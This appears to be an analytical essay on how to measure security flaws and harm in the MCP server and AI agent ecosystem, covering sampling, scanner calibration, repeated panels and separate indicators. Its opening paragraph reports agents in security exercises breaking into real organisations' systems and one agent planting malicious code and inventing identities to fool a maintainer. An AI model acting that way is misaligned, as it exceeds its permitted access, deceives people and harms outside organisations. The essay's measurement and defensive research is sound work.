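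Agents can do harm without an outside attacker, and a record of attacks on agents would miss it. The security company Cogent recounts three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in summer 2026, in which Claude models taking part in security exercises reached the internet and broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth by September. The UK's AI Security Institute found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of its 122 test runs. In one, an agent put malicious code into a public project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. Those tests asked agents to hack, so the rate of 10 in 122 is weak evidence of how an office assistant would behave.

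### From flawed to harmed

The decoy that drew 24 attackers was hit about once every three or four days. Zhou and colleagues found 3,233 live MCP servers without a login, and if attackers reach those at a roughly similar rate, they have already been inside many of them. Yet only a few victims have been named publicly, including Mittwald and Chainstack.

Two explanations are plausible, and both are probably partly true. Many of those servers are probably only tests or demonstrations, so an attacker who gets in may often find nothing worth taking. Some owners may also have lost data without noticing, or noticed and kept quiet. The existing sources can't show how much each explanation contributes, because the few owners who publish an incident aren't a random sample.

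Dividing the number of known victims by the number of flawed servers doesn't give the chance that a flaw leads to harm, because not all the victims were harmed through flawed servers. Chainstack's server, for example, might have passed a scan of its code. A dental practice that lost its billing list to a planted invitation would also count as a victim, even if every program it ran had no flaws.

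## What would a sound measurement require?

A measurement is useful only if somebody will act on the result, so a sound design starts with the decision it should inform. Registry operators deciding whether to review every new server need to know what share of listed servers have a severe flaw. Maintainers of the protocol's programming kits, who could make a login the default, need to know what share of live servers anyone can use without logging in. An insurer needs to know how often a break-in leads to a loss. One study can hardly serve all three, because each needs a different population and a different test.

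Suppose a registry's operators would pay for reviews if more than 7.5% of their servers had a severe flaw. That decision determines the population (the servers listed on a stated day), the unit (one server, however many versions or packages it has) and the precision needed. An estimate of 9%, plus or minus three points, would be too imprecise because the true rate could be on either side of 7.5%. The operators also have to decide beforehand how to treat placeholders that contain no code, copies of the same project, and servers built for teaching, such as damn-vulnerable-MCP-server.

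### Listing the servers

A registry has a list of its own servers, but measuring the whole ecosystem requires merging several catalogues, and even a large merged list can be skewed. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) examines 6,137 servers from two existing collections. Three marketplaces supplied over two thirds of them, which the paper takes as a sign that its data represent the ecosystem. But the concentration may only reflect where the collections' builders looked.

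Merging catalogues also makes a server listed in three of them three times as likely to be drawn as a server listed in one. The researcher must either remove duplicates before sampling or give each draw of that server a weight of one third.

MCP servers are too rare to study by probing random internet addresses, which Durumeric and colleagues suggest for getting a representative sample of services. Random probing would avoid the catalogues' biases, but if there are about 21,000 servers and 61.5% answer at a numerical address, as in Censys's April scan, a random 0.1% of all addresses and ports would contain about 13 of them. Researchers therefore need lists, and can use capture-recapture to estimate roughly how many servers the lists missed.

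Some servers will not appear on any list. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their search of FOFA and Shodan may miss servers behind firewalls, private networks or content delivery networks (which relay a site's traffic). *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) describes how the mechanism that gives remote servers their basic protection also makes it harder for automated scans to verify that protection.

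### How many servers to read

For a plain random sample, the number of servers depends on the expected share $p$ and the acceptable margin $d$. With a share of 5% and a margin of one point, at 95% confidence,

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times p(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{3.84 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}{0.01^2} \approx 1{,}825.$$

The required sample size hardly depends on the size of the registry. It is about 1,700 for a registry of 24,135 servers and 1,825 for one of ten million. The margin of error matters much more, since a margin of two percentage points would require only 457 servers. Simple random sampling is impractical for very rare things. Estimating a share of 0.1%, roughly that of confirmed malicious skills, to within 0.05 percentage points would require more than 15,000 items.

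Even an inaccurate scanner can reduce the reading, provided that reviewers read some of the servers it flagged and some that it didn't. Suppose it flags 15% of the registry. Reviewers read 300 flagged servers and find that half are flawed, then read 700 unflagged ones and find flaws in 2%. The estimate for the registry is

$$0.15 \times 0.50 + 0.85 \times 0.02 = 9.2\%,$$

and its margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{0.15^2 \times \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{300} + 0.85^2 \times \frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{700}} \approx 1.2 \text{ points}.$$

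A plain sample of 1,000 servers would have a margin of 1.8 points, and would need about 2,140 servers to reduce the margin to 1.2. The difference matters to the operators with the 7.5% threshold because a margin of 1.2 gives a range of 8.0% to 10.4%, which is entirely above the threshold, while a margin of 1.8 gives a range of 7.4% to 11.0%, which includes it.

The gain comes from the unflagged group, where samples vary little because nearly every server is sound. The method doesn't rely on the scanner being right, and it doesn't need error rates from another study, as the Rogan-Gladen correction often does. If the scanner were useless and 9.2% of each group were flawed, the margin would be 1.9 points, barely worse than with no scanner. The best possible split, 387 flagged and 613 unflagged, would reduce the margin by only about 0.02 points.

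Leaving out the unflagged servers is the serious mistake. Reading only 1,000 flagged servers would give an estimate of 7.5% with a margin of error of half a percentage point, but it would miss nearly a fifth of the flawed servers. Trend Micro says its estimate ranges from 600 to 1,650 mainly because of the findings that its stricter agent discarded.

Kraishan read 120 unflagged files, but the rate of missed flaws per file is hard to convert into a number of flawed servers. Using the same 414 labels on whole servers from both groups would have given a margin of about 1.9 points if the rates in the example held. But reading a whole server takes longer than checking one finding, and Kraishan would have lost the separate precision figure for each class of weakness.

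Operators who care more about users than listings can give widely used servers more weight in the sample. If the 200 most-installed servers account for 80% of installations, for example, reviewers can read all 200, which adds no sampling error, and then draw 800 of the rest with odds proportional to their installations. If 9% of those 800 are flawed, the margin of error for the share of all installations that are of flawed servers is 0.4 percentage points.

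Weighting the sample by use would change which tools reviewers look at. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites a study by Stein of 177,436 tools, in which software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. If every tool were equally likely to be sampled, about a third of the sample would come from fields that account for about a tenth of downloads. Users don't download remote servers, so researchers need another measure of use for those.

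### Reading them

Researchers should define a severe flaw before they see any results. TrendAI found issues in 60% of servers if a missing login counted as one, and in 23% if it didn't. A researcher who sets the definition after seeing both figures can choose which one to report. A pilot helps to settle the rules. After its sweep, Trend Micro advises starting with a small random set, verifying it and refining the method before scaling up.

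The rules should specify how to count cases that nobody can decide. Kraishan counted them as false alarms, which lowers the estimate. If 30 of the 300 flagged servers in the example were undecidable, the choice of how to count them would change the estimate by 1.5 points, more than the whole sampling margin. A study should therefore publish the estimate both ways, with these cases counted as false alarms and as real problems.

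Two people should label each server separately, without knowing whether the scanner flagged it, and a third should settle disagreements. Labeling errors distort the estimate most among the unflagged servers. If reviewers wrongly found a flaw in 1% of the sound servers in that group, the estimate would rise by 0.8 points. Researchers can check for the opposite error by mixing in some servers with known flaws and counting how many the reviewers miss. If reviewers are still unsure about a server after reading its code, they can run a copy. Chen and colleagues already have more than 37,288 servers running, which would save much of that work.

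Finally, the study has to account for the servers it couldn't read. Kraishan did this well, reporting for example that 2,548 servers pointed to repositories that no longer exist. Such gaps can cause more error than sampling does. Suppose the 9.2% came from a study that, like Kraishan's, got the code of only 66.3% of the registry. The share for the whole registry would be 6.1% if none of the missing servers were flawed and 39.8% if all of them were. Both extremes are unlikely, but if the missing servers were twice as likely to be flawed as the ones it read, the true share would be 12.3%, well outside the margin of 1.2 points.

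### Has the ecosystem changed, or the instrument?

A second measurement is useful only if the researcher can separate changes in the servers from changes in the method. SpiderRating's *We Scanned 5,928 MCP Servers, Then Manually Audited the Worst Ones* shows how easily a change in method can alter a figure. The company's scanner gave 114 servers the lowest grade. After a manual audit, the company corrected 16 ratings and the number fell to 98, a 14% drop, although no server had changed. The audit covered only the worst-rated servers, so it could lower this number but not raise it, and servers that the scanner had graded too high kept their grades.

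Padilla's four runs mix the two kinds of change. The first, for example, was a calibration run that searched fewer sources.

Checking the same servers each quarter, as a fixed panel, is the best way to detect small changes. Suppose 92 of 1,000 panel servers are flawed in the first quarter. By the next quarter, maintainers have fixed 15 of them and five previously sound servers have acquired a flaw, so 82 are flawed. The rate has fallen by 1.0 percentage point, with a margin of error of 0.9, because only the 20 servers that changed contribute any uncertainty. If the same counts came from two separate samples of 1,000, the margin would be 2.5 points, and there might have been no fall at all.

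However, a panel becomes less representative as servers shut down and new ones appear, so researchers should add a sample of new servers each quarter. They should also report the servers that disappeared as a separate category. If flawed servers disappear more often than sound ones, leaving out the missing servers makes the panel's security appear to improve.

When the scanner changes, the old and new versions should both run on the same servers for at least one period. Suppose the old scanner flags 15% of servers in spring and 14% in summer, and the new one flags 20% in summer. The overlap shows that the flagged share fell by one point on the old scanner and that switching scanners added six points. Without the overlap, the published figures would show only a rise from 15% to 20%.

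Freezing a scanner is harder when it contains a language model, because the company that runs the model can retire it. Koc and colleagues report that a single model, GPT-5.5, produced 99.6% of the ClawHub verdicts in their snapshot. When the registry changes models, the number of "suspicious" skills could rise suddenly. Researchers can avoid this by using a model with downloadable weights and keeping the exact version.

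Researchers can also keep the code they scan. All the source files in Kraishan's census take up 1.9 GB, so a new scanner can be run on every earlier snapshot with little computing. Live tests can't be rerun on saved files, so the old and new probes have to contact the same servers in the same week.

### Six indicators and no index

The steps from a flawed server to a harmed user need separate figures, because each can move without the others.

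| Step | Indicator | Where the data would come from |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed software | Share of installations running a server with a confirmed severe flaw | The sample that reviewers read |
| Misled agent | Share of test scenarios in which a widely used agent obeys planted text, for an attacker with a stated number of attempts | Laboratory tests on default settings |
| Open to strangers | Share of live remote servers that act, or return private data, for a caller without a login | Hosting firms, or tests with the owners' consent |
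| Attacked | Number of separate sources per month that misuse a tool on a standard decoy | Identical decoys in several networks |
| Broken into | Confirmed break-ins per 1,000 monitored servers per year | Hosting firms' and owners' logs |
| Harmed | Incidents with a loss, with the money, records or working hours lost | Incident reports and insurance claims |

Combining these into one score could hide important changes. If the share of flawed software fell by a fifth while break-ins rose by a fifth, an index that averaged the two changes would stay the same, even though together they would suggest that attackers had moved to something the reviewers weren't looking for.

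Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*, show what goes into a composite score. They ran code analysers on 222 MCP server repositories written in Python, each with more than 100 stars, and found at least one weakness in 191 (86%). They gave each repository a risk score from 0 to 100, based on two public catalogues, one of software weaknesses and one of attack patterns. The weakness catalogue gives no likelihood of exploitation for 76.4% of its entries. The researchers filled in missing values from the attack-pattern catalogue or from related weaknesses where they could, and discarded the rest of the entries with missing values.

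The score is low for the weaknesses most distinctive to agents. The weakness behind prompt injection, in which a server uses its own authority on an attacker's behalf, scores 5 out of 100. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such scores may miss the true risk, which depends on what the server can access.

Their final step also rules out comparison over time, because it rescales the results so that the least risky repository gets 0 and the riskiest gets 100. If every repository's risk halved, the scores would stay the same.

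Koc and colleagues object to a single number on similar grounds. ClawHub's scanners look for different things, and merging their results "erases the most useful structure in the data". A price index can combine bread and rent because both are priced in the same currency and statisticians know how much households spend on each. There is no comparable common unit or set of weights for combining an open database with a misled agent.

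Proposals for national cybersecurity statistics are not specific to agents, but most of them also call for a few separate figures. Aspen Digital proposes a dashboard, and *cyber metrics for key decision makers* proposes six national metrics and an institution to support them.

In *Counting the Costs*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, Scott (2025) argues that harm should come first, because counts of vulnerabilities describe the inside of the system while policy exists to reduce losses. When auditors criticised the US cybersecurity strategy for lacking outcome measures, the office responsible replied that such measures "do not currently exist in the cybersecurity field in general". If agents are to have one headline figure, it should be harm, but harm has the worst data, so measurement would have to rely mostly on the other five figures for some years.

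### How the existing studies compare

The table sets five studies against the main requirements.

| Study | Population | Checked by hand | Unflagged items checked | Reviewers | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Whole official registry, with losses reported | 294 findings | 120 files | One | No |
| Trend Micro | About 19,000 GitHub repositories | 438 findings | None | Number not given | No |
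| Padilla | Live servers found through eleven sources | Findings that scored at least 70 out of 100 | None | One | Four runs, with changing coverage |
| Koc and colleagues | Nearly every skill on ClawHub | No human labels released | None | None | Planned |
| Xiong and Zhang | 276 ClawHub skills with an exact archived copy | 180 skills | Yes, in the same sample | Two, who couldn't see the scanners' results | No |

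No study in the table meets every requirement, and none weights its figure by installations. Kraishan has the best list of servers and the fullest account of what is missing from it. Xiong and Zhang have the best labels, but their population is too narrow to generalise from. Koc and colleagues have released a fixed, numbered version of their data and plan to add human labels, mainly for skills on which scanners disagree. A team that applied Xiong and Zhang's labelling to 1,000 servers from Kraishan's list would have most of the design above.

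### Who has the missing data

Registries record when an entry changed but not what its tools do. Kraishan recommends that they keep every version of the tool definitions, publish a machine-readable list of the differences between versions, and ask users to consent again when a server moves to another host. The recommendations are meant to protect users, but they would also let researchers see changes that are now invisible.

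Only the companies that make agents and chat applications can see how many people have connected a given server, including the local servers that no internet scan reaches. A researcher could send them the list of 1,000 sampled servers and get back a range for each, such as "100 to 1,000 installations", without receiving any data about individuals.

Hosting firms can see the servers behind their own protective layers, and their logs would show break-ins that owners never noticed. Padilla suggests that platforms such as Vercel, Railway and Hugging Face should scan for servers that offer shell tools without a login and warn the owners. A platform that did so would also have an exact count of such servers among those it hosts.

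Scott argues that a single federal office, modeled on the agencies that publish US inflation, employment and health statistics, should collect this data because government has the clearest incentive and the best means. That seems right for data on harm, since only a government can make companies report losses. Scott also wants existing reporting rules to require consistent, updated measures of impact.

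Sampling the software requires patient reviewers who don't sell security scanners, so a university group or a non-profit could do it. Competing companies might also be more willing to share installation counts with a group that doesn't regulate them.

NIST, the US standards agency, has started to ask about measurement. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) includes a question about how to track the volume of agent traffic on the open internet over time. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report that respondents wanted government to offer guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards. NIST (2026) has also launched an initiative on standards for agents, with listening sessions on what holds back their adoption. These steps fall far short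 of a statistical programme, and NIST cut back its analysis of CVE records in April.

### Objections

The main expense of a sound measurement would be reviewers' time. Kraishan fetched the whole registry's available code in about eight hours, but if a careful reading takes an hour per server, two reviewers would need a total of 2,000 hours for both to read the code of 1,000 servers, a little over one person's working year. Later rounds should take less time because reviewers would read only the lines that had changed. They would still have to return to most of the panel, since half of the repositories in Kraishan's census had changed within the previous 16 days. If this is too expensive, a sample a quarter of the size would double the margin of error to about 2.4 points, which is still far more useful than having to choose between 7.6% and 96.89%.

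The ecosystem changes so fast that results for individual servers go out of date within days. Shares usually change more slowly, just as an unemployment rate can hold steady while millions of people change jobs. Padilla expects other researchers to find similar shares in a new sample even after the original servers have gone. Even a careful snapshot overrepresents long-lived servers, because a server that stays up for 30 days is 30 times as likely to be in it as one that lasts a day. A share of the servers live on a given date is therefore a different quantity from a share of all servers that ever ran, and researchers have to state which one they report.

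The strongest objection is that most agents are private. Padilla notes that local servers may be the majority, and outside researchers can't see those or the servers inside company networks. Organisations could volunteer to give a measurement team access, but those that did would probably be better run than the rest. The team could gauge that bias by comparing the volunteers' public servers with everybody else's. If the volunteers' public servers had half the usual share of flaws, their private ones would probably have fewer flaws than other private servers too. Until a panel of volunteers exists, any figure for public servers should be labelled "public" wherever it appears.

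Publishing a list of open servers would help attackers. Durumeric and colleagues describe how Censys moved from giving everyone all its data to tailored access after attackers used scan engines to find targets. Publishing percentages and methods helps attackers much less, since they can run scanners themselves. Kraishan's release replaces the names of flawed servers with salted hashes, which are codes computed from each name and a secret value. The value must stay secret because registry names are public, and anyone who had it could hash all 21,643 names and look for matches. Kraishan also shortened the quoted evidence and held back the rows with passwords that seemed to work. These precautions stop other researchers from rechecking the labels, so the full data should go to vetted researchers under an agreement, once maintainers have had time to fix the flaws.
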